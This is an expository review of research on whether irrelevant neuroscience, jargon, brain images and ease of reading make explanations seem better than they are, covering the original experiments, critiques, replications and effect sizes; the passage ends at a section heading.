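# How irrelevant technical detail and ease of reading affect the judged quality of explanations

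## What does it mean for an explanation to seem better than it is?

An explanation seems better than it is when a feature such as its vocabulary or how easy it is to read raises people's ratings of it without improving it. People who know little about a subject can seldom check an explanation themselves, so they judge it partly by such features. In the best-known example, Deena Weisberg and colleagues found in 2008 that people without advanced training gave higher ratings to explanations of behaviour, particularly weak ones, when these included irrelevant neuroscience. Researchers call this the seductive allure effect, and they have since looked for similar effects with equations, specialist terms and other technical content.

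### One explanation in four versions

One item from the 2008 experiment concerns the "curse of knowledge". Researchers gave participants a list of facts that about half of people knew, and asked which ones they knew and what percentage of other people would know them. Participants who knew a fact overestimated the percentage. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might answer 80 per cent, when the correct figure was 50.

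*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) contains four explanations of this result, lightly edited from the original. The good version is that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad version is that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, and are much better at judging what they know themselves. The other two versions add the same opening sentence to each of these: brain scans indicate that the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge.

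The bad version is a circular explanation, which only restates what it is supposed to explain. Anyone who has read the description of the experiment already knows that people misjudge what others know.

The brain sentence is also empty, though less obviously, because it is worded like a cause. Every judgement depends on some activity in the brain, so naming a region does not explain why this judgement comes out too high. The sentence would fit equally well if participants had put the percentage too low. Only the good version gives a reason, with or without the sentence. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, describe the neuroscience in these items as a translation of the phenomenon into brain terms, such as replacing "how people process faces" with a phrase about the brain area that responds to faces. Expert neuroscientists agreed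 that the added wording did not explain why the phenomena happened.

The mention of self-knowledge might suggest to an attentive reader that people consult their own minds when they think about other people's, which would make the circular version with the brain sentence slightly better than the one without it. Weisberg and colleagues acknowledge that such additions may have improved the explanations in some way, despite the experts' verdict. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, addressed a version of this problem by inventing terms, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis". The invented terms still made circular explanations more satisfying, even though no participant could have known what they meant.

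To show that an explanation seems better than it is, researchers need to show that its rating rose while its quality, judged by an independent standard, stayed the same. In the neuroscience experiments, that standard is the logic of the explanation, as assessed by experts. In research on learning, it is more often the accuracy of the content or what people can answer afterwards.

### What the ratings measure

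We also need to specify the rating, because researchers have asked people about explanations in several ways. The questions on satisfaction, comprehensibility and truth in the table below follow Cruz and Lombrozo. The question about a person's own understanding follows Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*.

| Measure | What researchers ask or test | What a high score is compatible with |
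|---|---|---|
| Explanatory satisfaction | How satisfying the reader found the explanation | The reader could not follow it |
| Comprehensibility | How easily the reader could understand and connect its statements | The explanation is circular or false |
| Judged truth | How far the reader thinks the explanation is true | The explanation is true but explains nothing |
| Convincingness | How far the explanation persuades the reader | The proposed cause is wrong |
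| Confidence in one's own understanding | How well the reader claims to understand the subject | The reader fails a test on it |
| Tested understanding | Questions with right and wrong answers | The reader disliked the explanation |

The circular account of the curse of knowledge is easy to read, and the little it says is true, so a careful reader could give it high marks for comprehensibility and truth but the lowest possible mark for satisfaction. Convincingness is harder to interpret than the other ratings, because people usually don't dispute the phenomenon itself when they ask for an explanation. A person who calls an explanation convincing may mean that the proposed cause is the right one, or only that the phenomenon occurs.

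Jargon can make an explanation more satisfying to readers but harder for them to understand. In an experiment with 737 people, Cruz and Lombrozo used circular explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as the light that some sweets give off when crushed. In one version, they replaced plain words with jargon, specialist terms that most readers outside the field do not know, such as "charged leptons". This raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale and lowered comprehensibility by 0.48. Adding jargon to fuller explanations lowered both ratings.

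Confidence is a poor guide to tested understanding, and researchers measure the mismatch in two ways. Absolute accuracy is the distance between how well people think they did and how well they did. In one condition of *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* (2025), readers of plain texts judged their understanding at 0.54 on average and scored 0.41 on the test. Average judgements exceeded average scores in every other condition too. Relative accuracy concerns ranking: whether people score better on the texts they believe they understood better. The common statistic is gamma, which researchers compute from pairs of texts:

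gamma = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs, leaving out ties)

*Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension* (2026) reports average values of about 0.25 to 0.27 across studies. This means that about 63 of every 100 pairs are in the right order, compared with 50 by guessing. People's sense of their own understanding is therefore only a weak guide to how much they understand.

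Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, made two videos about force, of similar length and designed to be equally comprehensible. One was correct. The other taught two common errors, that a body needs a force to keep moving and that a moving body has force stored in it. They randomly assigned 149 learners, most of whom knew little physics, to watch one of the videos. The two groups believed equally strongly that they had understood, but those who watched the wrong video held more misconceptions and fewer correct ideas. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had predicted that the wrong video would produce the stronger belief, because its errors fit everyday experience (a bicycle does stop when the rider stops pedalling), but the results did not support this. Equal confidence with unequal knowledge is still enough for an illusion of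 understanding, which is a belief that one understands something better than a test shows.

Viewers on a public platform can also approve of an explanation that contains the same kind of error. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer cite a German video whose examples, in their view, suggest that bodies can store force. In June 2021 it had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes. Developers also use human ratings to train AI systems, so a feature that raises ratings without improving an explanation could become more common in those systems' answers. Cruz and Lombrozo raise this possibility for jargon, though they did not test it.

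### Technical detail and ease of reading

This report covers two kinds of feature, irrelevant technical detail and ease of reading. Irrelevant technical detail is technical content, such as neuroscience, an equation, jargon or a formula, that adds nothing to the logic of an explanation. The frontal lobe sentence is an example.

The second family works through processing fluency, the ease a person feels when taking in a text, an image or a speaker. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (2024), a review of research on aesthetic judgement, distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of recognising a stimulus, from conceptual fluency, the ease of working out its meaning. A sharp typeface would help with the first and a familiar idea with the second. The review also distinguishes absolute ease from relative ease. For example, a moderately clear paragraph may feel very clear after a page of dense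 prose.

People use the feeling of ease as evidence about other things. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024) gives the example of someone who leaves an exam feeling that it was easy and concludes that they did well. Such conclusions are right often enough that people rely on them, but they are sometimes badly wrong. Likewise, a text may be easy to read because the writer understood the subject and set it out in order, or because the writer left out everything difficult.

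The two families seem to conflict. Jargon makes a text harder to read, and *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* found, in an experiment with 650 people, that it did so even when the text defined the terms. If ease of reading raises ratings, a sentence about frontal lobe circuitry should lower them. Part of the conflict may come from comparing unlike experiments. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that the researchers who found benefits from jargon mostly added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were, while those who found harm mostly replaced plain words with it in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were.

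### How researchers test for an effect

Väth and colleagues used both a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one version of the material, and a within-subjects design, in which each participant sees all of them. In their classroom experiment at the University of Göttingen, each student received a paper slip and rated one of four explanations of the curse of knowledge. In their online study, each participant rated all four kinds of explanation, each paired with a different phenomenon, because a person who read four versions of one item would notice what had changed. The researchers had to balance the pairings across participants because some phenomena get higher ratings than others regardless of the explanation.

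Some people rate generously and others harshly. A within-subjects design removes that difference by comparing each person's ratings with one another, so it needs fewer participants. But participants can compare the versions, notice the technical terms and guess the purpose of the study. A between-subjects design is closer to ordinary reading, in which people usually see one explanation and have nothing to compare it with. In one experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo presented the explanations as social media posts and showed each participant either jargon or none. They left out their usual question about jargon to avoid drawing attention to it.

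Experiments also use different scales. Students in the Göttingen classroom rated from −2 to 2 and the online participants from −3 to 3, so a difference of half a point does not mean the same in both. A standardised effect size makes such differences easier to compare by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. The most common version is Cohen's d, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

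Zemla and Corral asked 329 students to rate how well they understood 41 devices, such as a stapler or a car. Half of the students saw a picture of each device whole, and the others saw it with its parts exposed. Students who saw the exposed parts rated their understanding lower, with an average of 4.22 out of 7 (standard deviation 1.91), compared with 5.37 (standard deviation 1.71) for those who saw whole pictures. The difference is 1.15 points. The two standard deviations combine to about 1.81 (the square root of the average of their squares), so d = 1.15 / 1.81, or roughly 0.63.

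The effect size d depends on which standard deviation the calculation uses. Students' averages over 41 devices vary less than single ratings do, and if the calculation uses those averages, the test statistic that Zemla and Corral report for the same comparison implies a d of about 1.2. Effect sizes from different papers are comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way. Statistical significance does not measure how large an effect is. A significant result would be surprising if there were no effect, and with thousands of participants even a trivial difference can be significant.

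A single experiment can also mislead by chance, so researchers repeat experiments. In a direct replication, they follow the original materials and procedure as closely as they can with new participants. In a conceptual replication, they test the same hypothesis with changed materials or methods. Success with changed methods suggests that the finding extends beyond the original items, but failure is harder to interpret. Väth and colleagues moved the neuroscience into a separate sentence, added a German translation and used a within-subjects design throughout. They list all three changes, along with chance, as possible reasons some of their results differed from those of the 2008 study.

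In a meta-analysis, researchers average the effect sizes from many experiments, usually giving more weight to the larger or more precise ones, and examine how much the results vary. According to Väth and colleagues, Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of the seductive allure effect covers 60 experiments with 13,800 participants. Such an average is steadier than any single result, but it will be too high if experiments that found nothing stayed unpublished. It is also limited by what the original experiments measured. If they asked people only how satisfying or good an explanation was, the average cannot show whether anyone understood the subject better.

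## Does irrelevant neuroscience make an explanation seem better?

The seductive allure effect takes its name from *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008). The experiments covered 18 psychological phenomena, including the curse of knowledge, with four versions of the explanation for each. Participants rated how satisfying they found the explanations, from −3 to +3.

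The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. Each novice and expert read both good and bad explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without it. There were too few students to divide this way, so each student read all four kinds.

All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but it did not raise novices' ratings of good ones. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of neuroscience depended on the quality of the explanation. It suggests that neuroscience makes circularity harder to notice, which would not affect good explanations because they aren't circular.

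Neuroscience did not improve the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. A single neuroscience course did not have this effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins note in a follow-up paper, *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), that students on the course were more attracted to the irrelevant material than the novices, who came from an introductory psychology pool. However, the course group had only 22 students. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, points out that the experts were older (27 on average, against 20) and may also have differed in education, intelligence and beliefs. Their resistance may therefore not have come from knowing neuroscience.

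### Objections to the original materials

Neuroskeptic thought the 2008 paper was excellent but argued that it had not shown neuroscience in particular to be alluring. The explanations with neuroscience were longer and gave two reasons instead of one. Neuroskeptic proposed adding a "double psychology" condition, with extra psychological material in place of the neuroscience. According to The Neurocritic's *The Smouldering Glances of Neuroscience Information* (2014), other critics also raised the problem of length, including a blogger who had participated in Weisberg's research. Weisberg and colleagues had themselves written that people might be responding to "some more general property" of the added information.

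In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found another problem with the items' sentence structure. The plain version of the bad explanation of the curse of knowledge put the restatement directly after "because". The version with neuroscience put the frontal lobe circuitry there and moved the restatement to a separate sentence, so readers may have overlooked the circularity even if the neuroscience had no appeal of its own. This would also explain why adding neuroscience made only the bad explanations seem better.

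The added material may also have been informative, and the mention of self-knowledge in the same item might be an example. Christian Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, made this objection to a later study that used popular articles about education. He wrote that the brain findings in those articles came from real studies and arguably gave readers a reason to trust the claims.

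Another of the original items is open to a similar objection. Babies see a hand place a doll on a stage and then a second doll behind a screen. When the screen drops, they look for longer if only one doll is there. The good explanation is that they expected two dolls and were surprised. The bad one is that looking time reflects how much they liked the display. In the supplement *Full Stimulus Set for Study 1*, the neuroscience version of the bad explanation adds that a part of the brain involved in maths governed how long the babies looked. A reader could reasonably infer from this that the babies' behaviour has something to do with number, an idea the plain version doesn't contain.

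Neuroskeptic also thought it impossible to say whether the effect was large. The average ratings all lay between −1 and +1, and neuroscience added about one point on the seven-point scale. One way to judge the effect's size is to compare it with the difference that a good explanation makes in the same experiment, which the follow-up studies allow.

### Separating neuroscience from length

Weisberg and colleagues tested the length objection on four of the 18 phenomena. They chose phenomena for which a pilot sample had consistently judged the bad explanations worse than the good ones. The participants were 204 undergraduates and 177 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. (These figures, from the method section, add up to 381, but the abstract gives 322.) Each person read only long or only short explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without it.

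In the item about the dolls, the original bad explanation has 41 words without neuroscience and 66 with it. The researchers lengthened the plain version to 66 words by adding that babies' understanding of numbers governed how long they looked. They also cut the version with neuroscience to 42 words, which avoids a risk in earlier researchers' method of controlling for length only by adding material to the plain version. If readers dislike the added material, the version with neuroscience will look better by comparison.

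Explanations had an average rating of 0.34 with neuroscience and 0.11 without it. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. The two effects were independent, so length could not account for the effect of neuroscience. But the critics were right that length matters, since it raised ratings about as much as neuroscience did. The preference for length came from women, while men rated long and short explanations about equally. Weisberg and colleagues had no explanation for this difference.

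The long plain versions resemble Neuroskeptic's "double psychology" condition because their padding refers only to psychology. In the item about the dolls, the padding gives the same hint about number as the neuroscience does, so the long plain version of that item is also relevant to the objection about real information.

Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.23 points. This is a small effect, with a d of roughly 0.13, given a standard deviation of about 1.8. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones, about three times the gain from neuroscience.

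The effect also varied between items. Neuroscience clearly raised ratings for the babies and for a supposed gender difference in spatial reasoning, but not for the other two phenomena. One of these was the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid series of pictures miss a target that comes soon after another. In that item the neuroscience had its own sentence, which Weisberg and colleagues suggest made it easier to recognise as irrelevant. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Fernandez-Duque and colleagues put the neuroscience in its own sentence in every item and found larger effects.

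The other exception was a finding that people answer questions about imagined objects in much the same way as questions about objects they can see. The good explanation was that imagining uses the same process as seeing, and the neuroscience referred to activity in the visual cortex. This is some evidence for the explanation, since it suggests that people use the visual system when they imagine things. If raters had been responding to real evidence, the neuroscience should have raised ratings more for this item than for the others. It had no significant effect on this item's ratings, although it did raise them in a later study in the same paper.

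### Choosing between two explanations

In their second study, Weisberg and colleagues showed people a good and a bad explanation side by side and asked which was more satisfying, with the option to answer that the two were equal. Half of the 260 participants (255 according to the abstract) were undergraduates and half were Mechanical Turk workers.

| Which explanations contained neuroscience | Share of trials on which people chose the good one |
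|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, people generally succeeded in choosing the good explanation except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. But even then they chose the good explanation about half the time, more often than the one-third expected from random choice among three answers. The drop came mainly from the undergraduates. The Mechanical Turk workers' results did not differ significantly between the condition without neuroscience and the one where only the bad explanation had it.

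These results do not fit well with the idea that neuroscience hides circularity. If it did, people should have struggled when both explanations contained neuroscience, but they did best then. A simpler account is that people favour whichever explanation contains neuroscience. When both do, neither has that advantage, and people can choose on quality.

The reasons people gave are consistent with this. Participants treated the neuroscience as a strength in 84 per cent of the comments that mentioned the brain. One wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts". Undergraduates gave such reasons about twice as often as the Mechanical Turk workers, though still on fewer than one trial in six. A few participants saw the problem, including an undergraduate who objected that naming frontal lobe areas "just states where the processing is occurring".

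### Mentioning the brain in plain words

Neuroscience explanations usually contain jargon, so people might be responding to the technical terms rather than to the mention of the brain. Weisberg and colleagues separated the two in their third study. Some participants read about "brain scans" and "the brain region known to be involved in math", while others read about "fMRI scans" and "the parietal lobe". The researchers excluded 50 people who failed an attention check, which left 170 (159 according to the abstract).

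The neuroscience explanations received almost the same ratings with and without technical terms, averaging about 0.29. Comparable explanations without neuroscience averaged −0.03. Weisberg and colleagues concluded that any reference to the brain is enough to make an explanation seem better, and that technical terms add nothing.

The comparison between plain and technical wording is stronger than the comparison with explanations without neuroscience, because the researchers assigned people to either plain or technical wording. The ratings without neuroscience came from the first study, whose participants did not have to pass an attention check or justify their answers. Those requirements may affect ratings whatever the explanation says. Jargon could still help in other cases, since even the plain version here mentioned brain scans. It already sounded scientific, so technical terms may have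 had little to add.

### Comparing neuroscience with other sciences

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues ran four experiments with 385 students at two American universities, using all 18 phenomena from the 2008 study. They put the irrelevant sentence at the end of each explanation, where it could not interrupt the argument or change its grammar. Each student rated the quality of 18 explanations, some good and some circular. The researchers also replaced the neuroscience with irrelevant material from the social sciences or from "hard" sciences such as genetics, physics and computer science.

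For example, one phenomenon involved mental rotation, in which people imagine an object rotating. The neuroscience sentence described brain activity in the parietal and occipital lobes. According to the social science sentence, industrialisation affects how people perceive complex objects, and according to the hard science sentence, a genetic variation correlates with performance on the task.

The table shows how much adding neuroscience raised explanations' ratings in these experiments and in two of the 2015 studies by Weisberg and colleagues. All the ratings used seven-point scales.

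| Experiment | What the researchers compared neuroscience with | Gain from neuroscience | Gain from a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisberg and colleagues, first study | No neuroscience, with length controlled | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Weisberg and colleagues, third study | No neuroscience, using ratings from the first study | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, experiment 1 | No added sentence | 0.88 | 0.70 |
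| Experiment 2 | No added sentence | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Experiment 2 | Social science | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Experiment 3 | Hard science | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 3 | Social science | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 4 | Hard science | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Experiment 4 | Social science | 0.29 | 0.54 |

Experiment 1 was the only one in which an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised ratings more than a good explanation did. In the other comparisons, neuroscience raised ratings about a third to two-thirds as much as a good explanation. Adding a brain image in experiment 1 raised ratings by a further 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant.

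Adding a sentence of neuroscience raised ratings much less in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, though the gain was still significant. Between experiments, the researchers had reworded some of the neuroscience to make sure it explained nothing. In the attentional blink item, for instance, they removed a reference to frontal lobe areas that deal with attention and said only that areas in the frontal lobe were active. Part of the gain in experiment 1 may therefore have come from information in the added sentences. But the researchers also removed some jargon and changed the layout, and they did not randomly assign people to the old or new wording, so it is not clear which change mattered.

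Neuroscience raised the ratings of good and circular explanations equally in all four experiments, unlike in 2008. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues did not explain this difference. Better grammar might account for it, since the new sentences no longer made a restatement harder to notice. But Weisberg and colleagues kept the original wording in the long neuroscience versions of their first study, and their best-fitting model did not include an interaction between neuroscience and quality either.

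They also tested whether careful thinkers were less influenced by irrelevant neuroscience. Students judged the logic of short arguments and solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. One puzzle asked how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. In three of the four experiments, students who did well on at least some of these tests were better at distinguishing good explanations from circular ones. But neuroscience influenced their ratings about as much as it influenced other students' ratings, apart from one weak correlation in experiment 2. This is further evidence that people can recognize a bad explanation and still rate it higher because it mentions the brain.

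The comparison with hard science is also evidence against prestige as the explanation. Students admired the natural sciences more than the social sciences, and neuroscience most of all. If they were deferring to respected disciplines, genetics and physics should have raised ratings much more than sociology. Explanations with hard science scored 0.20 points higher than those with social science in experiment 3, but 0.07 points lower in experiment 4. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that people see the brain as the engine of the mind and therefore treat neuroscience as the right kind of explanation for behaviour.

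### Neuroscience in news articles

Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) tested the effect in a more familiar setting by having participants read a mock news article about psychological research, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The research in the articles was flawed, so a careful reader had reasons to doubt it. According to Weisberg and colleagues, Rhodes and colleagues also matched the length of the two versions.

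According to their abstract, which The Neurocritic reproduces, neuroscience made people believe they better understood the mechanism behind the behaviour. It had a smaller effect on how they rated the quality of the article and of the scientists. The analysis controlled for people's skill in scientific reasoning, their habits of thought and what they already believed about the claim.

Irrelevant neuroscience does not explain how the behaviour comes about, so Rhodes and colleagues suggest that the added confidence is an illusion of explanatory depth. This worry differs from the one in the 2008 paper, because people who believe they already understand the mechanism have less reason to ask questions about an explanation than people who only find it satisfying.

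### What the controls leave open

Length alone cannot explain these results. The effect does not require brain images or the interrupted argument and altered grammar of the 2008 items. It is less certain that the effect is specific to neuroscience.

The sentences about other sciences may have seemed less relevant to the phenomena. In the item about the babies and the dolls, for example, the hard science sentence said that the babies' eye movements followed Fitts' law, a formula for how long it takes to reach a target. That has little to do with why they looked longer at one doll. To check whether the sentences differed in quality, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked 39 other students to judge them in isolation. The neuroscience sentences averaged 4.57 on a seven-point scale, lower than the hard science sentences (5.03) and higher than the social science sentences (4.36). But these students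 did not see the phenomena, so they could not judge relevance, which Fernandez-Duque and colleagues accept is part of the quality of an argument.

Experiments 3 and 4 also lacked a condition with no added sentence, so they show that neuroscience did better than hard science, but not whether hard science raised ratings, lowered them or left them unchanged. If an irrelevant fact about genes lowers ratings, that accounts for part of the advantage of neuroscience in those experiments. Experiment 2 included explanations with no added sentence, and compared with these, social science raised ratings by a non-significant 0.18 points.

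The closest comparison for added neuroscience is added psychology, which is just as relevant to behaviour but less prestigious. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues did not test this. The padding in the first study by Weisberg and colleagues is only a partial substitute, because it covered four phenomena and the researchers wrote it to be superfluous. A stronger test would compare an irrelevant brain finding with an equally specific psychological finding of the same length.

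All of these studies also used explanations of psychology, as Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor point out. That makes it hard to tell whether people value neuroscience in particular or any reference to a more basic science (reductive information). If the second is true, irrelevant chemistry should make a biological explanation seem better. People may also sense a missing step between cause and effect and assume that the neuroscience supplies it. Weisberg and colleagues saw some sign of this, because neuroscience seemed to help more in items whose wording gave it a causal role, such as the claim that the parietal lobe "governed" the babies' expectations. But they had only four items, which also differed in other ways, so they could not test the idea properly.

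## Which findings failed to replicate, and how large is the effect that remains?

The claim that pictures of the brain make research seem more credible has fared worst in replications. Experiments on neuroscience wording have given steadier support, although the average effect is small and the results vary a great deal. Writers often cite the two claims together because the papers behind them appeared at about the same time.

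### Brain images

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students three short articles about fictitious brain imaging studies, each with a flaw in its reasoning. One article reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves mathematical skill. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text only, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning in each made sense. Students gave the highest ratings to articles with a brain image, while adding a bar graph made no difference.

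A brain image is also more complex than a bar graph, and complexity alone might impress people. McCabe and Castel's second experiment therefore compared brain images with topographical maps of brain activity, which are just as colourful but harder to recognise as a brain. The brain images did better, but the result (t = 1.85, with 128 students) is significant only in a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it checks only for a difference in the predicted direction.

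In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", with or without a brain image. They then rated how much they agreed that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. The image raised agreement by 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

In McCabe and Castel's television article, the brain image gave slightly more information than the bar graph, although they considered the pictures in their first two experiments "informationally equivalent". The graph showed only how active the temporal lobe was overall, while the image also showed which parts were active. The article's argument depended on the two activities being alike, so matching patches on a brain were slightly better evidence than matching bars. Some of the image's advantage may therefore have been reasonable.

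McCabe and Castel described their effects as small to medium. Other writers made stronger claims, including one in a medical journal who warned that brain images "can be extremely misleading". Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, collected several such overstatements. They had wanted to build on the finding but had difficulty reproducing it.

Michael and colleagues then ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, all based on the BBC article because it had produced the largest effect. Five used the article alone. The other five added a passage in which experts criticised the claim, because in the original data the image had a larger effect when this passage was present. The researchers found this surprising, since criticism should make evidence less persuasive.

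In four of the ten experiments, people who saw the image agreed slightly less than those who did not. Only one experiment, with 68 participants, found a significant effect. Combining all ten with the original data gave a difference of 0.07 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.00 to 0.14. The results varied about as much as chance would produce, and neither age nor education changed the effect of the image.

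Two more teams found no effect of brain images on credibility. Gruber and Dickerson (2012), in *Persuasive images in popular science*, asked undergraduates to judge a fictional science article with a brain image, another kind of image or none, and ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. Hook and Farah (2013), in *Look Again*, ran three experiments with a total of 988 people, comparing brain images with photographs and, in two experiments, with bar charts.

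The table shows how much a brain image raised readers' ratings of an article's reasoning or their agreement with its conclusion. McCabe and Castel reported their own effect sizes. The others are calculated from published averages and standard deviations.

| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | Effect of the brain image (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe and Castel, experiment 1 | 156 | No image or a bar graph | 0.26 |
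| Experiment 2 | 128 | A topographical map | 0.20 |
| Experiment 3 | 108 | No image | 0.40 |
| Hook and Farah, experiment 1 | 180 | A photograph | 0.32 |
| Experiment 1 | 180 | A bar chart | 0.17 |
| Experiment 2 | 194 | A photograph | −0.08 |
| Experiment 3 | 614 | A photograph | −0.03 |
| Experiment 3 | 614 | A bar chart | 0.08 |
| Michael and colleagues, combined with the original data | 1,971, plus the original 108 | No image | 0.11 |

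The effects shrink as the experiments get larger, as we would expect if the early results were partly luck. With 108 participants in two equal groups, a difference is significant only if d reaches about 0.38. If the true effect is about 0.1, an experiment of that size will usually produce no significant result, and any significant estimate in the right direction will be several times too large.

Hook and Farah also asked people to rate how interesting, innovative, surprising and worthy of public funding the research was. In their first experiment, people rated the research 78 out of 100 for interest when it appeared with a brain image, and about 70 when it appeared with other pictures. This difference disappeared in the two larger experiments, which used real news stories about topics such as love and bullying. The images also had no more effect on people who believe that the mind is separate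 from the body than on other people. Some commentators had suggested that people with this belief find brain images fascinating because they are surprised to see thoughts and feelings in physical form.

Together, the two sets of null results make it unlikely that brain images have a special power to persuade, though neither is decisive alone. Michael and colleagues tested only one article, so their estimate is precise for that article and less certain for others. Hook and Farah used six texts but always included a picture, so they could not tell whether pictures in general add credibility.

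### Why might wording work when images do not?

Growing public scepticism about neuroscience after 2008 cannot explain why the images failed, because adding neuroscience to circular explanations still made people more satisfied with them. Michael and colleagues repeated this part of the 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues in five online experiments with 797 people. Neuroscience raised satisfaction in all five, by between 0.16 and 0.45 points, although the smallest gain was not significant. When they combined their results with the original one, the estimate was 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57.

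A more likely reason is that the two kinds of experiment make different comparisons. The image experiments added a picture to articles that were already about brain research, while the wording experiments compared people who read some neuroscience with people who read none. Michael and colleagues suggest that an image may add little once the text has persuaded people. Consistent with this, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that adding a brain image to an explanation that already mentioned the brain raised ratings by only 0.05 points.

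Michael and colleagues also suggest that a picture helps people when they can connect it with something they already know. A diagram of a bicycle pump can make a description of the pump easier to follow, but a scan of the frontal lobes may be no more useful than an ink blot to someone who doesn't know what the frontal lobes do. The researchers did not test this idea. If it is right, brain images should have more effect on people who know some neuroscience.

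### Mock jurors

Lawyers and ethicists worried that brain scans would sway juries. Researchers have tested this with mock jurors, who read about an invented case and give a verdict or recommend a sentence. Hook and Farah review several of these studies, and the results are mixed, much as they are for articles.

McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011) told mock jurors about evidence that a defendant was lying. The jurors gave more guilty verdicts when the evidence came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, than when it came from a polygraph or a camera that measured facial temperature. The difference disappeared when a lawyer criticised the method in cross-examination. None of the jurors saw a brain image, and the descriptions of the methods differed in content, so the jurors may have had reasons to trust fMRI more.

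Researchers who showed brain images found that the images added little. In two 2011 papers, Schweitzer and colleagues reported that jurors found neuroscience testimony more convincing than other testimony, but that adding a brain image did not further affect their decisions. Greene and Cahill (2012) found that images influenced recommended sentences no more than neuropsychological test results did. An earlier study found more insanity verdicts when defendants had a history of brain damage, but its brain images always came with extra written testimony, which may explain the result.

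These studies also differ from the ones about circular explanations because evidence of brain damage can be relevant to whether a defendant could control their actions. A juror who takes it into account isn't necessarily making a mistake. To show that neuroscience misleads jurors, researchers would need to show that it affects verdicts more than its relevance justifies.

The same problem affects a large experiment on addiction. Racine, Sattler and Escande (2017), in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, asked 2,378 people in Germany how much free will they attributed to someone addicted to alcohol or cocaine. Some first read a text about addiction and the brain, some saw a brain image, some received both, and a control group received nothing. The neuroscience text and imagery lowered one measure of free will, and only for cocaine. People's education and knowledge of neuroscience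 made a larger difference than the text or image did. Because the control group received no information, any information about addiction might have produced the effect for cocaine, even if it didn't mention the brain.

### Prior beliefs

People may also accept neuroscience when it supports what they already think. Scurich and Shniderman (2014) tested this in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* with an invented newspaper article about the death penalty. In it, researchers showed violent offenders a video of an execution or of solitary confinement and then scanned their brains. Some participants read that the scans differed, which a scientist took as evidence that the death penalty deters crime. Others read that the scans did not differ and that the death penalty does not deter crime.

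The 150 participants then answered ten questions about the quality of the study and about neuroscience. Supporters of the death penalty gave higher ratings when the scans suggested that it deters crime, and opponents gave higher ratings when they suggested the opposite. In a second experiment, 149 other people read about scans that did or did not show that a fetus feels pain. Supporters and opponents of abortion showed the same pattern, more strongly. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and they had found it decades earlier when people read ordinary social science research on the death penalty.

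Scurich and Shniderman conclude that people treat neuroscience much like any other science, but every version of their articles contained neuroscience, so they had no control condition. If another group had read the same claims about deterrence, based on crime statistics instead of brain scans, supporters and opponents might have disagreed just as much while both giving lower ratings. That would mean neuroscience has an appeal of its own, in addition to the effect of people's beliefs.

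The experiments show that neuroscience doesn't override strong opinions, but they are otherwise only marginally relevant to the seductive allure effect. Few people have a stake in why the curse of knowledge or the attentional blink occurs, so prior beliefs are unlikely to explain why an irrelevant sentence about the brain makes explanations of these phenomena more satisfying.

### The average across 60 experiments

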